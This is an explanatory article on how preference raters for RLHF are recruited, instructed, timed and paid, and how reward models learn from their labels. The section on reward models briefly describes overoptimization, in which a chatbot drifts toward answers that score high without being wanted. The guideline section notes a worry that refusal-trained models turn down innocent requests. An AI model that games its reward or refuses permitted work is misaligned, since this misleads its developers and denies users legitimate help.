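# How Commercial Preference Raters Are Timed, Paid and Managed, and What Reward Models Learn from Them

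## What preference rating is and who does the work

Preference rating is the work of reading two or more answers that an AI model gave to the same prompt and recording which is better. Companies that build chatbots buy these judgments in bulk. They use the judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters, the people who make the judgments, are also called annotators, labelers or contributors in job advertisements and research papers. Most of them work under contract for a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and sells their judgments to AI developers.

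### One task on the rater's screen

A rater opens a task and sees a prompt, two answers side by side and a place to record a choice. Depending on the project, the rater either just picks an answer or marks a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". On some projects, the rater also writes a sentence or two of reasons.

Suppose the question is how many days a landlord in Ohio has to return a deposit. Answer A gives 30 days, in two plain sentences. Answer B gives 45 days, runs to three paragraphs and cites a section of the state code. Any rater can see at a glance which answer is longer, friendlier or better organized, but has to leave the page and look up the statute to find out whether either is correct.

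*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI collected such ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company found about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI to judge answers. To speed things up, each rater ranked four to nine answers at once. When the team evaluated finished models, raters also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Customers had written most of the prompts, so raters had to infer what a stranger wanted, and they were told to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear.

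Early in the project, raters marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that a rater could answer by reading the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

### How the choices train a reward model

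A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that they could not treat those 36 pairs as separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples but predicted new ones poorly. Its predictions improved when they kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training item.

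The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training ties these numbers to the raters' choices through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73 times in 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together by a larger amount. Over many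 thousands of comparisons, the scores settle roughly where the predicted shares match the observed ones. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result.

The formula has no term for the rater's reason. A gap of 1 in favor of the 30-day answer could come from raters who looked up the Ohio code or from raters who like short answers.

RLHF then puts the score to work. The chatbot receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in OpenAI's case) adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can overoptimize: the chatbot drifts toward answers that earn a high score without being answers that people would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the chatbot's output departs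 from that of the model they started with. In simplified form, the chatbot maximizes

r(answer) − β · log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

where β sets how tightly the starting model holds it back. Developers can repeat the cycle, with new comparisons on the improved model's answers, a new reward model and another round of training.

By rating answers, a small number of people can greatly influence how a model behaves. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Evaluators preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the training aimed at the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

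They also measured how consistent that group was. Two raters agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent of the time, so they did about as well as a second rater would have. But these figures all measure agreement with raters. If most raters liked the answer with the citation, a reward model could score perfectly on this measure and still favor 45 days over 30.

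### The firms between the developer and the rater

In 2022 the researchers who wanted the data wrote the instructions themselves and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Much of the industry now relies on contractors to manage raters. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Google's contract for AI work with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on that contract in May 2025. When it could not hire enough people itself, it brought in more through staffing agencies, and after the agencies took their cut these raters earned around two-thirds of their coworkers' wages. Google said that the raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. An organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven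 to ten contractors, but no public count exists.

Raters at the end of the contracting chain often do not know whom they work for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a Verge investigation, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who took work through the vendor Mercor. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. The project ended within days, without warning. Another rater, Victoria, told Bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time for each task, that work beyond the limit went unpaid, and that team leads rarely replied when raters asked about changed guidelines. These two accounts cannot show how common this is, but they show that the chain allows a developer to change the conditions under which raters make judgments without ever hearing from them.

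Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Snorkel AI sells finished datasets instead of charging for labor, which its chief executive, Alex Ratner, says lets it pay experts more, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Buyers of finished datasets presumably don't see a bill for hours, so they have less information about how long anyone spent on a judgment.

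Mercor is among the largest of these firms in late 2026. It raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network has more than five million experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 people each day, which would be about 0.6 percent of that network.

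Scale AI, which supplied raters for InstructGPT, operates the platforms Outlier and Remotasks, and Meta has owned 49 percent of it since June 2025. According to *Feeding the machine*, the other major supplier of chatbot ratings came to be Surge AI, the company behind the platform DataAnnotation. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had seen poor data from vendors in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Surge was valued at $25 billion in 2025. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, is taking in money from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Turing, Micro1 and the British platform Prolific also supply people for this work.

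### Generalists, specialists and staff

Vendors sort raters into generalists and specialists, sometimes by credentials more than by tasks. GlobalLogic's "super raters" usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, yet Fraizer found them doing the same kind of work as the generalists for a higher wage. Other specialists do work that depends on their expertise. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes cardiologists who invent complex cardiac cases, review the reports that an AI system writes about them and rank its answers. Generalists could rank those reports too, but they would judge them mostly on how well they were written.

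Demand has moved toward specialists. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, and top advertised rates range from $7.50 an hour for Tagalog-language work in the Philippines to $400 an hour for an American civil rights attorney.

In-house raters are the developer's own researchers and other staff. They are few and expensive, and a developer can use their judgments as a standard for checking other raters' work. But in an earlier project on text summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did on their own, broader task.

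### The human work that remains in 2026

AI developers still ask people to choose between two answers, but they now collect several other kinds of human judgment as well. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do for it.

One kind of rating work is scoring. On Katya's second Mercor project, raters read conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and graded the chatbot on set criteria such as tone and how well it followed instructions.

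Her first project had been to write such criteria. Several hundred people wrote prompts and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Another person or a model can use this list, called a rubric, to score new answers. 科技迷M explains that developers began to pay for rubrics because chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers pay professionals to write down what a good one contains.

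Large projects divide these jobs among teams. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a Mercor project on social work in which one team of 40 contractors writes assignments from fictional case files, a second reviews the AI's answers, and a third adds further information. Hundreds of people take part, each handling one segment.

Human and machine work have become hardest to separate in checking. At Snorkel, experts write the tasks and rubrics while AI models do much of the quality control. Vendors also hire specialists to verify AI output. Ratner expects all valuable training data to involve both human input and automation for the foreseeable future. He sells that combination, so his forecast warrants some caution, but the practices at Mercor and Snorkel fit it. It is much less clear how often a person looks at a preference label that a model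 produced.

### What developers disclose

The Claude Opus 5 system card has a two-sentence passage on crowd workers. In it, Anthropic commits to working with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and mentions wellness standards in its procurement contracts. It does not name any platform there or give wages, the number of workers or the time per comparison.

The European Union's AI Act requires a second document, a summary of the data used to train a model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also for Claude Opus 5, confirms that the company used preference data in reinforcement learning. It describes private datasets from third parties only as covering "diverse domains and content types". It also lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, data from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic data, but does not state how much of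 the preference data came from each. The form has headings for licensed, crawled, user and synthetic data, but none for the labor behind them.

Most of what outsiders know about how preference raters are timed and paid comes from job advertisements, lawsuits and workers who talk to reporters. These sources are good evidence that a practice exists but much weaker evidence of how widespread it is, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk and confidentiality clauses discourage everyone else.

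A developer's records could show whether the rater with the Ohio deposit question had time to open the state code, and whether the rater was paid for that time. Without those records, we have to infer from partial evidence what a rater can check under these conditions and what the reward model learns as a result.

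## Writing the guidelines raters follow

Before a rater can choose between the two answers about the Ohio deposit, developers and data vendors have to define "better" in written guidelines. The guidelines need to specify which criteria matter and in what order, what counts as an error, how much checking the rater should do, when the rater may skip a task, and what to record when neither answer seems better.

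Each of these decisions can change the label. Suppose the correct limit is 30 days, so answer A is right, and the extra paragraphs in answer B explain which deductions a landlord may make. A generalist with no legal training might record any of the labels below, depending only on the instruction.

| Instruction | Likely label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Put helpfulness first | B | It covers more of what a tenant needs |
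| Put accuracy first and look up every figure | A | The state code gives 30 days |
| Put accuracy first, but rely on what you know | B | The citation looks like evidence |
| Judge only brevity | A | It has two sentences |
| Skip subjects you don't know | None | The task goes to someone else or drops out |
| Rate the parts you understand | B, with a note | It looks better organized |
| Mark a tie if you can't tell | Tie | The rater doesn't know the law |

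### Which criterion comes first

When OpenAI's raters labeled training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had them treat "helpfulness to the user as the most important criteria", above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed this order: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful."

They put truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation because these are "what we really care about". Putting harmlessness first in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. Risks differ between applications, so they wanted customers to be able to adjust what the model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They left these problems to later work.

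The evaluation guidelines also made an exception, under which raters should prefer the more helpful answer, but only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" subjects such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. The deposit question asks for legal advice, so a rater who knew the correct limit would have to choose A, however useful B's paragraphs on deductions were. If the question were about houseplants, the rater could choose a much more helpful answer despite a small error.

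The reward model was therefore trained on a different definition of "better" from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished chatbot. Truthfulness still improved. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on labels that put truthfulness first, so we can't tell from their results how much the order of priorities in training reduced truthfulness. The finished models still sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, an error that the evaluation guidelines specifically described.

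Other projects avoid ranking the criteria by separating them. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how well AI models evaluate AI agents, raters compare two conversations on a single named criterion and ignore everything else. The instructions warn that a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion. For the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters score each answer on five scales of 1 to 5, then rank the answers by strength of preference. They also justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and the ranking in 10 to 50. Raters still have to weigh the criteria to produce the ranking, but their written reasons let a reviewer see why they preferred an answer, such as for its citation.

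Developers publish more about how their models should resolve conflicts than about how their raters should. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for the model to follow when goals conflict. OpenAI trains its models toward these principles but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. Outsiders know about its recent instructions to raters mostly from leaks.

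### What counts as an error

OpenAI counted evasion as misleading in the InstructGPT evaluation guidelines. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, an answer that began "It's not totally clear" was wrong, because a truthful answer would correct the premise. When rating a summary, raters had to count any made-up detail that was not in the source text as an error.

Safety rules call for finer distinctions. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025) describes an 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", that the vendor had left open to anyone with the link. In it, Surge told raters that a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general explanation in response to "how do people break into office buildings?" The chatbot could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people but should refuse to write an essay accusing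 them of pushing an agenda. Raters were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Few people would infer all of these labels from a general definition of harm, so raters depend heavily on the sample cases.

Surge wrote that most of its changes to the guidelines let chatbots do more. It also told raters that if they marked an answer as unsafe but thought it was fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". That advice pushes labels toward "safe", and Blum quotes no matching advice for raters who think a permitted answer is dangerous. A Surge spokesperson said that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. That is hard to reconcile with the document's last update in July 2024, a year before Blum's article, and with its introduction, which explains the new rules to raters. Nobody has shown which models, if any, were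 trained on labels made under these guidelines.

Medical questions show how much guidelines can differ. Surge's document prohibited all medical advice and had the chatbot refer users to a professional. If one answer gave a correct drug dose and another sent the user to a doctor, a rater following Surge's rule would choose the referral, while a rater following OpenAI's evaluation guidelines would probably choose the answer with the dose because it is accurate and more helpful.

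Meta's rules were looser still. An internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", permitted chatbots to generate false medical information, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training Meta's products, according to a passage from the same report quoted in Willison's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Permitting false answers did not amount to telling raters to prefer them. But when guidelines define only what is allowed, a rater comparing two permitted answers has to supply the criterion for choosing between them.

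### How much checking to expect

In 2023, Google told contractors rating Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, to grade some answers "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes these instructions from Bloomberg, which obtained the documents and reported that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes to grade an answer. In one training example, Google asked contractors to judge whether Bard's dosage recommendations for Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, were helpful and true.

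A light check is reasonable for many chatbot answers. A poem contains few facts, and a quick search will confirm the capital of Peru. A lisinopril dose needs more checking because the right dose depends on the patient's condition and other medicines. A rater could find a matching number in a minute and still approve bad advice. A guideline could set the amount of checking by subject, with a full check for medical and legal questions and a quick one for the rest.

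OpenAI's more recent Project Lily seems to require little fact-checking. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes leaked guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of answers. The guides define an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. But according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They watch for flattery, a patronizing tone, excessive emojis and claims of personal experience, such as "as a chef, I like to..."

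Answer B's figure of forty-five days is wrong, but not obviously, so B could score very well under these rules. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks facts. If so, the division of labor makes sense as long as OpenAI treats Project Lily's scores as judgments of style and intent. If it later used them to measure overall quality, that measure would not account for B's error.

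Guidelines also have to specify which tools raters may use. The 29 full-time annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, could use any tool they needed to verify facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators consult search engines and leading AI models under strict rules that depended on the task and on how objective or controversial the question was. To save time, the team had AI models check batches of objective comparisons first, but a person still generally read the answers.

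Contractors on OpenAI projects face the opposite rule. Leaked guidelines quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* prohibit reviewers from using AI to review work or write feedback, and the ban covers Grammarly and AI translation. A developer buying human judgment has good reason to forbid raters from copying a chatbot's opinion, but the ban also removes a fast way to find the relevant section of the Ohio code. Developers who impose it should therefore allow more time for ordinary searching.

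Sometimes the vendor decides what counts as a reliable source. Surge gave gig workers fine-tuning Anthropic's models a list of websites to use and avoid, stored in an open Google Drive folder, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The approved sites included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while The New York Times and Reddit were among those to avoid. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. If so, a developer can approve careful criteria without knowing which sources its raters use to apply them.

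### When a rater may skip

Until December 2024, contractors who rated Gemini for GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it. Google then replaced that rule with "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." It told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. TechCrunch saw the documents, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reproduces both versions.

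Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that raters could now skip a task only if it lacked essential material, such as the full prompt or answer, or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. A niche question about cardiology was no longer a reason to skip. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to give the prompt to someone better able to judge it.

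Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. It also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand.

Google's explanation has some merit. A person who knows no cardiology can see that an answer ignored half the question or is an unreadable block of text. If every non-specialist skipped every technical prompt, Google would get very little feedback on how technical answers are presented. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) found the explanation broadly plausible but doubted that it would reassure everyone.

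The defense depends on what happens to the note. Suppose a rater prefers answer B for its layout and writes "no knowledge of Ohio law" in a comment box. If an engineer exports only the preference column, B enters the dataset as the better answer, just as if a lawyer had chosen it. Google's statement does not settle the question, because ratings could shape the chatbot through a reward model without "directly" affecting it, and Google has not explained how it handles partial ratings.

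Some raters' accounts also suggest that they could not always stick to the parts they understood. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an investigation by Varsha Bansal in which a GlobalLogic "super rater" described getting one query on astrophysics and another on math. He said he had "no knowledge" of either but was instructed to check their accuracy. This is only one person's account, but it describes the task that Google, in its defense, assumes raters will skip.

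A safer form would have separate fields for accuracy and presentation, with "could not assess" as an option under accuracy. The Cheems project instead assigned prompts to annotators according to their expertise and past performance. That requires experts, who are presumably harder to find for Gemini's range of subjects than for a research dataset.

### How to record a tie

OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT raters to mark ties when answers seemed similar in quality. For the final evaluations, it also told them to mark a tie when two similarly helpful answers were untruthful or harmful in different ways and they could not tell which was more likely to hurt someone. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs from reward model training, so a ranking of four answers with one tied pair supplied five training comparisons instead of six.

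Forcing raters to choose can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Suppose 100 raters see the deposit question. Twenty look up the law and choose A, and 80 can't tell. If the 80 mark ties and the developer drops them, every remaining label favors A. If the guidelines forbid ties and 60 of the 80 pick B because it looks more thorough, the final count is 40 for A and 60 for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when A scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, below B. However, a tie option only helps raters who realize they can't tell, since anyone convinced by the citation will choose B either way.

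Raters may record a tie because two answers seem equally good or because they don't know which is better, and developers would want to treat those cases differently. In PADMÉ, raters must pick a side but then mark their confidence as 0 for a guess, 50 for a leaning or 100 for certainty. Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators discarded comparisons they could not decide. Project Lily's reviewers score each answer from 1 to 7, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, so two answers that both get a 5 are tied even if the reviewer didn't mean to call them equal.

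### When the guidelines change

Ouyang and colleagues revised their guidelines when they found them confusing or inconsistent, and as they worked out what they wanted to measure. Raters could ask them questions directly, and all 19 who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. Those 19 were fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors, and satisfied raters may have been more likely to respond.

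Raters on larger projects describe a much less orderly process. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Tom's Hardware relays the Project Lily reviewer's account that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Vendors' handling of documents probably made this worse. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI ran client projects from public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. The 85 exposed documents included at least seven confidential Google manuals, with advice on how contractors should address Bard's weaknesses.

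Some guideline changes reverse the label an answer receives. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new rules saying that a model could repeat a user's hate speech or sexually explicit material without committing a safety violation, as long as the model had not generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said that answers that were unacceptable the year before became "perfectly permissible". Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. Even if that is true, a rater following the new rules would accept some answers that a colleague had marked as violations months earlier.

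Rereading takes time that a rater may not get paid for. At two minutes a page, Surge's 83 pages would take 2 hours and 46 minutes. Unless the vendor pays separately for reading, a rater on per-task pay earns nothing in that time and so has a reason to skim. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that about 34 percent of working time on one data-work platform is unpaid. The estimate doesn't separate out time spent reading guidelines, and there seems to be no public measurement of how many raters read a revision before they return to work.

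Changing a rule during collection can cause more labeling errors than expected. Suppose a developer changes a rule halfway through collecting 10,000 comparisons, and the new rule would reverse 12 percent of labels. Of the first 5,000 comparisons, 600 now have the wrong label. If raters who still apply the old rule do 40 percent of the remaining work, they add another 240. In total, 840 labels are wrong, or 8.4 percent of the dataset.

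Recording the guideline version with every label lets the developer find the earlier 5,000 and relabel the affected ones. It doesn't help identify the later 240, because they carry the new version number even though the raters applied the old rule. To prevent such errors, the vendor has to pay raters for reading time, list the changes briefly with before-and-after examples, and have each rater label a few affected pairs correctly before resuming paid work.

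## Setting the time for each comparison

Once the guidelines are written, a developer or vendor sets a task timer, which is the time allowed or expected for one task. Some employers call it the average estimated time, or AET. A rater with an expected average of ten minutes can spend 20 on a hard comparison and make up the time on easy ones, but a rater with a ten-minute limit who needs 11 has to submit an unfinished judgment or none at all.

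### How a vendor arrives at a number

Vendors publish very little about how they set timers, and some raters say they know no more than outsiders. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, an employee of the staffing firm Digitive complained that nobody would explain which metrics the company collected or why.

The most direct method is a pilot run, in which the vendor times a few raters on sample tasks without setting a limit. Suppose ten pilot comparisons take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 12, 18 and 29 minutes. The mean is 10 minutes and the median is 6.5. As a hard limit, the mean would cut off three of the ten comparisons and the median would cut off five. The vendor would have to allow 18 minutes for raters to finish nine of the ten. The slow comparisons probably have the longest answers or the most facts to check.

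A vendor can also reset the time limit using the recorded times of current raters, which can shorten the limit even if no one works faster. If the same ten comparisons have a ten-minute limit, raters submit the three slow ones when time runs out, so the recorded times now average 7.1 minutes. If the vendor makes 7.1 minutes the new limit, the next average is about 6.1, and the one after that about 5.7. Because the recorded times no longer show how long the hard comparisons would have taken, the vendor can learn that the limit is too short only from an untimed sample.

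Sometimes the price determines the time limit. Say a client pays $4 for each comparison, and an hour of rating costs the vendor $30 in wages, management and overhead. The vendor breaks even at eight minutes per comparison. If a rival's bid pushes the price down to $2, the limit falls to four minutes, even though the answers are as long as before.

These dollar figures are invented, but one worker's account suggests that competition for contracts does affect timers. Another Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of all rating projects for Google warned raters in a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet." If the account is accurate, raters had to prove their speed before the vendor had won the work.

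### When the time runs out

A former worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier described projects in which tasks expired after one hour, and the worker lost both the work and the pay for it. A rater who is still undecided after 58 minutes therefore has a strong incentive to pick an answer and submit it.

Telus, another vendor, had a less strict rule, according to one of its workers. Raters who reviewed YouTube videos for rule violations could work past five minutes on a video but weren't paid for the extra time. The worker said a video could be three hours long. Five minutes at normal speed would cover less than 3 percent of that.

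Overruns can also count against a rater later. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss their metrics, and may suspend them until they pass a new test. The two groups don't separate suspensions for slowness from those for other reasons. A Digitive contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects called the AET "the almighty driver", especially when it came to layoffs, and said raters could not tell whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues. Fraizer reports that hundreds of GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. Under those conditions, raters may treat an expected time as a limit even when the software lets them keep working past it.

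How the timer ends a task also affects the dataset. When tasks expire, long and difficult comparisons are lost more often than short ones, so the reward model is trained on too few of them. When raters guess to finish in time, the comparison stays in the dataset and its label looks like any other. A developer can detect some of this guessing by storing the time spent with every label and looking for a cluster of submissions just before the limit. It could also give raters a "ran out of time" button that returns the task to the queue without a penalty, but this would only work if raters trusted that they wouldn't be penalized.

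### What researchers have measured

The best-documented time for a preference comparison is an average of around ten minutes, reported in OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages from the pages they found and use those passages to answer questions from a Reddit forum. Contractors then judged about 21,500 pairs of answers.

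OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI and paid them by the hour. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and each began with a paid trial of a few hours. Five contractors supplied about half of the project's data, so the average time mostly reflects practiced people who had no financial reason to hurry.

In the full procedure, a rater read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. After repeating this for the second answer, the rater compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and finally chose the better answer overall.

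For most of the project, however, the researchers required every step on only 10 percent of comparisons and let raters skip everything except the overall choice on the rest. The ten-minute average therefore probably understates how long the full procedure took.

Raters also did no independent research. Nakano and colleagues considered that too difficult and subjective, so they asked raters only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. In the Ohio deposit question, Answer B cites a section of the state code without quoting it, so the rater has to find it. If the relevant passage were attached, as it was in WebGPT's answers, the rater could save time by checking the answer's 45 days directly against the 30 days in the passage. The method still depends on the model picking a trustworthy and relevant passage, so raters had to judge the references too.

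For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They told a new group of contractors to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them. They placed less weight on this evaluation, partly because checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

WebGPT's raters took ten minutes per comparison, and two of them agreed 73 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate among InstructGPT's raters. These rates don't show whether the extra care helped, because the projects used different tasks and Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. WebGPT had no second group making the same comparisons in less time, say five minutes, to test this. Halving the time would also have reduced labor costs, since 21,500 comparisons take almost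 3,600 hours at ten minutes each and about 1,800 at five.

Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* worked faster, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes for each pair. Fewer than 20 people produced roughly 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 40 words in 10 seconds, so the fastest judgments must have involved very short answers or only partial reading, perhaps of pairs that AI models had already checked.

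The range is hard to use for planning without an average. If all 3,000 annotations in a busy week had taken the full five minutes, the total would have been 250 hours, or 12.5 hours each for 20 people. Either many annotators worked part-time or the range excludes other work, such as correcting the written criteria attached to each pair.

### What raters and company documents report

Timers in commercial work are harder to establish. The shortest deadline reported for Bard in 2023 was three minutes. GlobalLogic raters told Varsha Bansal, in the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprints, that a 30-minute timer had shrunk to 15 minutes. Bansal also reports a ten-minute limit on other work. A Digitive worker on GlobalLogic's Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task, and that managers closely monitored her times.

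Among these figures, only the cut from 30 minutes to 15 is a change over time. The shorter times, down to 5 minutes, come from other projects, and a five-minute task may have contained less text.

Some workers' accounts of their output imply much shorter times. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* cites testimony signed by eight GlobalLogic workers, who said they completed close to a thousand tasks a day. That leaves about 29 seconds per task in an eight-hour day. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who worked on Gemini, said that she and a team of four handled 12,000 queries in four days. If four people shared those queries equally and worked eight-hour days, they had about 38 seconds per query.

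A rater who used all of a 15-minute timer on every task would finish 32 tasks in that day. So these workers were almost certainly either doing much smaller tasks than comparing two long answers or not reading everything. The Christian Science Monitor also describes people grading answers, correcting them and editing poetry under the same job title, so "task" could mean many things.

| Date | Task | Time | Source | Kind of evidence |
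|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Compare two WebGPT answers with references | About 10 minutes on average | Nakano and colleagues | Measured by researchers |
| 2023 | Grade a Bard answer | As little as 3 minutes | Popular Science, relaying Bloomberg | Press report on company documents |
| 2024 | Handle Gemini queries for GlobalLogic | About 29 to 38 seconds, implied | The Christian Science Monitor | Workers' accounts, converted at 8 hours a day |
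| 2024–2025 | Rate AI answers for GlobalLogic | 30 minutes, later 15; 10 on other work | Bansal, reprinted by Casilli | Workers' accounts |
| 2025 | Check facts on GlobalLogic's Google projects | 5 minutes | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Worker's account |
| 2025 | Read, grade and comment on an essay-length text for Outlier | 5 minutes on average | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Former worker's account |
| 2025 | Review a YouTube video for Telus | 5 minutes paid | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Worker's account |
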